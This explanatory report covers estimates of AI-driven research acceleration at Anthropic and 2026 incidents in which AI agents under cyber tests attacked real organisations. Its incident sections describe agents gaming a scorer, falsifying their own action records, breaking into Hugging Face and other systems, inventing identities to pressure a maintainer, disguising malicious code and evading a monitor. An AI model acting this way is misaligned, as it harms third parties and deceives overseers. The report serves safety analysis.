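Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, argued that the figure still implies a lot. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he calculated, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces. He gave this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A simple model shows how such a calculation can work. Let research output be proportional to

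C^a × T^(1 − a),

where C is the amount of code, T is everything else a researcher does, and a is the share of time spent on coding. If a is one third and T stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. But if agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6.

Surveys give lower figures. Respondents to METR's survey (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. They thought the gain in value had been a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

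Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in October 2026. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the result very little weight.

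Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose 55% of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI does 12 times faster, such as writing code, and 45% goes on waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. The whole process then takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the old time, so progress doubles. If AI did the 55% instantly, progress would still be only 2.2 times as fast as before. One Anthropic researcher described the kind of gain that does reach the finished model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

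### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast the models themselves were improving, and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

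The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes METR's list of what its staff could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so its assessment depends on Anthropic's own test results.

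METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It dated each model by the day most employees could use it, not by its public release date. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate of about two years of earlier progress per year.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including interviews and data that the public cannot see. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

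The unreleased models were important to the result because a faster trend can look like a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 points at once. The index then rises by 19 points that year, as it would if the rate had become 1.9 times as high. The two cases differ in later models, which improve at the old rate after a jump but keep moving further above the old trend if the rate has changed.

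Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change, could explain the results of the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure by including newer unreleased models. Three models from about four months are useful evidence of a lasting change, but a short run of good results could produce the same pattern.

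### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and different assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because ability has no natural unit like the metre. Test results may show that model C is better than B and B better than A, but not whether the two gaps are equal. If an analyst assumes that the hardest questions are much harder than the rest, a recent model that solves them gets a much higher score, and recent progress looks faster. The problem is worse when models already answer nearly all the questions on a benchmark, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

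The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, so a return to a more normal pace would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true earlier rate was 36% higher than measured, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

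The figure of 1.4 is easier to reconcile with public data. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration on three of its four measures, but it was driven by reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, about a year before the speed-up that METR measured. The best public score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly steady rate since then, which suggests that part of the speed-up METR measured is specific to Anthropic or to its unreleased models.

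The tests also favour work that a computer or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, mentions METR's caveat that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. In programming, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A rise in test scores may therefore overstate the rise in useful work.

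The estimates still point to an acceleration despite these objections. The lowest is above 1, and several of the problems could also hide progress, since a model cannot score much higher on a test it has nearly completed. But the objections make 1.9 much less precise than its decimal place suggests, and "somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast" is a fairer description of what outsiders can know.

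### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. This counts against one of the explanations Todd had considered most plausible in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He suggested that Anthropic might have reached some abilities early by training an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it might be about five times as large. Gains from such an increase in size could not continue at the same rate.

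If compute grew no faster than before, the other sources of progress must have sped up by a larger factor than the total did. Suppose half of the old rate came from growth in training compute. For the total to rise from 1 to 1.9 while compute's share stays at 0.5, the rest has to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, a factor of 2.8.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The share was smaller in late 2025, when other causes probably played a large role. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit AI, and METR called its own figure very uncertain.

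Taken at face value, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, if the contributions add. If they multiply instead, the result is almost the same:

1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67.

With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, adding the contributions gives a rate of 1.2 to 2.6 from AI alone. Both calculations apply the October share to a whole year of progress, so they probably overstate AI's average effect over that year.

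Most of this speedup came from AI assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions were close. Whether AI assists people or works alone matters for the speed of any takeoff. When people direct the work, they can still decide what to try and when to stop, and the time they need limits how fast the whole process can go.

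### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

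Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also promised that the company would report its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks.

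McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training method that a rival could copy. It is weaker for information about bottlenecks, which outsiders need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Giving a confidential copy to a regulator or a second evaluator would let them check that evidence without revealing it to competitors. thezvi similarly proposes that the US Congress should demand the full report.

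Although METR had reasons to be independent, it also had reasons to be lenient. Bot Mutiny reports METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped to show whether AI was boosting safety work as much as capabilities work.

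### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's public estimates rose more slowly than the private evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

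METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but says those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. After METR's assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

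These statements are compatible, because a figure can be below 2 in July and above it in October, and "at least 1.5" allows for either. But a company has to decide what to do when a fixed threshold falls within its estimate's range of error. If it acts only once it is sure the threshold has been crossed, it will normally act late. METR (2026) found a related problem when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

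In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which measure who leads the work and are only loosely related to speed. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35. To reach METR's implied 1.7, some of the benefit would have to come from work that people still lead, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

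thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Neither allows for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to hand over.

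OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

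On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Under the definitions OpenAI published in April 2025, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", covers a superhuman research agent, or AI that, for several months, cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. A High rating is therefore a judgement about how useful the model is as an assistant. It does not establish that OpenAI's models are improving faster, because a shortage of chips could still limit progress even if the assistants are excellent.

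AI agents did less well in an experiment on complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 attempt research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did no better.

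Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred an approach close to their own. The models were also older than the internal ones METR studied. Still, the result matches METR's finding that AI mainly assists. Running the code is easier to automate than choosing experiments that would answer the question and recognising when they have not, so those two tasks may remain a bottleneck for longer.

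### A lasting doubling and an accelerating loop

A company can double its rate of progress without starting an acceleration that feeds on itself. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI better at research and so leads to m further units. Those lead to m² more, then m³, and the total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1.

Here m is the combined strength of the feedback loops that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. If m is 0.5, the sum is 2, so AI's help doubles the rate of progress and the rate then stays at that level. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the rate keeps rising for as long as the same conditions hold.

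The rate of progress could also double because of a single improvement in research tools, with no loop. The table compares three cases in which progress is twice as fast at the start. It assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that the total research effort supplied by human researchers and chips triples each year, and that each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. The figures are rates of progress, where 1 is the rate without AI.

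| Help from AI | Start | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles research effort once, then stays the same | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Grows with the square root of software efficiency (m = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grows in proportion to software efficiency (m = 1) | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 18 |

If AI's help with research stays constant, the speed-up fades, because each later improvement takes more research. Even a steady doubling requires AI to become more helpful over time. In the middle row, AI multiplies research effort by 2 at the start and by 6 a year later. The last row is an extreme case because it leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments and the months that a training run takes.

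If the acceleration at Anthropic has settled, AI's implied contribution of 1.7 corresponds to m ≈ 0.4. The loop would have to become about two and a half times as strong to keep accelerating by itself. METR's wider range, with the same 80% share, gives values of m from about 0.2 to 0.6. These figures could be too low, because part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which does not depend on AI's help with research. They could be too high if a one-off gain is still fading. As AI takes over more of the research, m should rise towards r, the return to software research, which may be above or below 1.

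In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technologist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. In the formula above, that means an m of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. A loop that weak is compatible with the bottom of METR's range, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate unless the acceleration is temporary or came mostly from something other than AI. Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, so he could not take the internal models into account.

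METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even a lack of bottlenecks would not show that the loop is strengthening, since progress could continue at twice the old rate without speeding up further.

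More benchmark results will eventually distinguish the three cases in the table, but not quickly. After six months, a company would have made progress that would have taken about 0.8, 1.0 or 1.3 years at the old rate, and noise in the scores could easily hide those differences. After a year, the totals would be about 1.5, 2.0 and 3.6 years. Evaluators would need scores for internal models, dated by when staff could first use them, and new tests hard enough to distinguish the best models. They would also need the same records from other companies to learn whether Anthropic is unusual.

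Other data could give an earlier answer. Annual figures for algorithmic efficiency, kept separate from growth in compute, would show whether research is speeding up. The time between one model's internal release and its successor's would show whether development cycles are getting shorter. A company could also randomly assign some research teams to use a model from six months earlier and compare their useful output with that of teams using the current model. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show how much more help each gain in capability brings, which staff polls and counts of code measure badly.

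## Unauthorised actions by AI agents on real systems in 2026

If a company improves its models twice as fast, it has half as long to learn how each one behaves before the next is ready. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked real computer systems or people unconnected with the tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

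All of the tests measured hacking skill. Testers hide a piece of secret data, called a flag, on a target computer, and an agent has to break in and retrieve it. The agents were therefore meant to attack something, which makes it harder to tell what the incidents imply about accidents. It helps to ask whether people built the ability on purpose, whether anyone intended the harmful use, what the agent was trying to achieve, and how much damage it did.

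### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included tasks that nobody can solve by the permitted method, perhaps 30–40% of the total.

The next day an agent stuck on one of these tasks started leaving messages where other agents could find them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other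 agents, and never meant to release it.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They could calculate a flag without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scoring program would have given them full marks for it. But the agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the program would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

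The agents spent the following days looking for ways past this imaginary obstacle. One agent coordinated much of the work, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but inform the group. Some learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries, all small trials, in about 7% of the records it examined. In the cases it saw, the agents said they were trying to mislead the scoring program, not people.

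On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. The group hoped records of earlier test runs stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to a different motive, finding ready-made solutions. METR thinks learning about the scoring was the stronger motive, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

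According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a single server to high-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Meanwhile, agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own research computers, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one cluster. A security alert that day prompted the investigation that uncovered the agents' actions.

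Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused because "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously.

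Tasks that seemed impossible were a major cause of the attack. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents had probed forbidden systems increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour.

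### Claude models that reached the real internet

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open.

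In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and in some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as unrelated to the exercise.

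Anthropic initially considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. To test those claims, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

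These results suggest that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, much like the motivated reasoning Pachocki described. They don't establish what, if anything, the model believed. The research model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its earlier decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first appeared.

A wider search found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but does not consider it worse. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

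### AISI's tests with live internet access

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access, with the developers' cyber filters switched off, to measure what they could do at their most capable. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

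In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team then noticed unusual network traffic, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. AISI has found no resulting harm.

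Some of the agents had a reason to look for forbidden routes, because a mistake in their instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

### Comparing the incidents

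| Incident | Was the ability built on purpose? | Was the harmful use intended? | What was the agent trying to achieve? | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (mainly an OpenAI research model) | Persistence and teamwork were; the unauthorised message board was not | No | To pass a test by learning how it was scored | Attackers controlled servers and copied private code and data |
| Company with a fictional target's name (Opus 4.7) | Unclear; the test measured hacking skill | No | To retrieve a flag | The model copied live data and deleted records |
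| Public software registry (Mythos 5) | Unclear; the test measured hacking skill | No | To retrieve a flag | 15 systems ran malicious code; the model entered one company's database |
| Scan of 9,000 targets (Anthropic research model) | Unclear; the test measured hacking skill | No | To retrieve a flag | The model broke into one company's application |
| January incident (early Opus 4.6) | Unclear; the test measured hacking skill | No | To finish a task it could not abandon | The model entered third-party systems |
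| Open-source project and related actions (mainly Mythos 5) | Unclear for hacking; AISI did not ask for deception | No | To solve a hacking challenge | None found |

People intended the agents to attack other targets. The agents worked competently towards a test score or a flag, and the methods they used caused the harm, so none of the incidents was a simple malfunction.

### The case against the engineering-difficulty argument

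In these incidents, AI agents did complex and harmful things in ordinary attempts to finish a task. Nobody designed a way for isolated agents to organise an attack, or asked a model to invent people to vouch for its code. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws.

The Hugging Face attack also exposes a weakness in multiplying the small probabilities of separate abilities. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. If 1,000 agents work alone, the chance that any single agent makes all three is

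1,000 × 0.005³, or about 1 in 8,000.

If the agents share everything they find, the group needs only one success for each discovery, and the chance that it makes all three is

(1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 98%.

Copies of one model have similar blind spots, so the true advantage is smaller than this. Sharing also cannot help with a step that none of them can do. But the comparison shows why the limits of one agent are a poor guide to what a thousand can do together. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

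The incidents are also a modest real example of instrumental convergence. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access, information and login details that might help the group. This goes beyond Thorstad's weakest claim, that power would help with many goals, because the agents actually sought power. It falls far short of his strongest claim because they sought access to pass a test.

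### The case for the engineering-difficulty argument

A defender can point out that OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to persist and collaborate, and that all the testers had asked their models to break into computers, so none of these agents turned to crime unexpectedly while doing ordinary office work. The Claude models needed only basic techniques to break into the three organisations in Anthropic's July report. A company that trains an agent to break into computers and tells it to attack a test system has built most of what is needed for an attack on a real one.

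Missing safeguards also mattered. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. These are the companies' own assessments, but they support Newport's diagnosis of reckless engineering.

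The agents were also less formidable than you would expect from their numbers. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Hundreds of agents worked for days, but METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way to defeat the non-existent scoring check. This is closer to the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect than to a plan to take over.

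The defence rebuts the claim that these agents came close to a catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to think serious accidents are unlikely, because it relies on safeguards rather than on the difficulty of building dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly thought they had cut their agents off from the internet. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Either better security or restraint by the models could have prevented the harm.

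### Missed warnings and the pauses that followed

Pinker's version of the argument relies on engineers noticing and correcting faults. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board, nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents doing the same thing, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

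The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions either, though the earliest dated from April. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and it began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. These discoveries are therefore weak evidence that people would discover most other incidents.

The companies responded quickly once they understood what had happened. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. OpenAI shut down the research model by 25 July. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and that its largest planned training run remained on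 hold. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", titotal's term for a hostile AI's failed attack. The agents were not hostile, but OpenAI tightened security much as titotal predicted. It did so voluntarily, although this delayed its research, and a company in a close race might be unwilling to accept the same delay.

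The fixes so far look partial. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so that figure may overstate the danger outside a test. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as not real.

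### How common and how serious such incidents are

Rates are hard to calculate because they require counting not only attacks but also the occasions on which an agent could have attacked and did not. AISI published the best figures, reporting unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 with the other five models. These runs were not independent, however. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI's conditions were also more likely to lead to unsanctioned actions than ordinary use is.

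Anthropic's rate of harmful runs depends heavily on the denominator. It found six among the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, and seven among its 481 million records, or about 1 in 69 million. Neither rate is the probability that Claude attacks a real system when it has the chance, because most of those records come from situations with no such opportunity. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. The share that joined the attack on Hugging Face would be 3.5% if it launched 20,000 agents and less than 1% if it launched 90,000.

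Reporting is selective too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. Without a common log, a company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that does neither.

Even the independent inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information. METR says the report notes every removal important to its conclusions, however. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had six days on site and more text than people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

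No developer or investigator reported an agent that improved itself or permanently escaped human control. The incidents are evidence about unintended harm, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast AI could improve. Hugging Face cut off its attackers and AISI stopped its runs, but Anthropic discovered its incidents only after the runs had ended, and one of those runs ended because the model itself stopped. An agent's influence could also outlast its run. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier attackers had left in a shared system and used it to regain administrator access.

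## What experts and forecasters expect

Governments and journalists often turn to surveys of experts because the growth models and the incidents of 2026 don't settle how fast AI could improve or how likely serious accidents are. Most surveys are about when advanced AI will arrive, which has little bearing on whether it would then improve suddenly. Survey questions about catastrophe usually cover deliberate misuse and accidents together.

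### AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then presented the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

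Researchers rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even", or 41–60%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. Because the survey gave each topic to a random subset of participants, only 299 people answered this question, according to the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread of answers for 2016:

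| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents chose one of the two lowest categories, so the median only just reached "about even".

Researchers gave lower probabilities when asked more concrete questions. In 2023 the median researcher saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. A fast takeoff lasts a year at most, so a median consistent with these answers would put its chance at no more than 10%. These answers can be compatible with giving the argument an even chance of being right, since someone may accept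 the feedback loop but expect it to take several years to build up.

AI Impacts published the latest survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Researchers answered in December 2024, before any of the incidents or company measurements of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, reports a median chance of 10% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. It gives no results for the intelligence-explosion questions.

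That question covers both accidents and misuse, but another part of the survey separates them. Asked about the next thirty years, 46% of researchers thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to get tools such as engineered viruses, and 83% said it of AI making false information easier to spread. These answers don't give probabilities, and respondents may have been more concerned about a likely harm than about a worse but less likely one. They are still a reason not to read the 10% as a forecast of accidents alone.

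A study of 272 specialists in AI risk has the same problem. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if present trends continued, and that five risks would still exceed 10% if people took reasonable precautions. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a purely financial disaster would count. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the highest estimate was 21.5% by 2030, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That category includes harm from misuse as well as from AI with the wrong goals.

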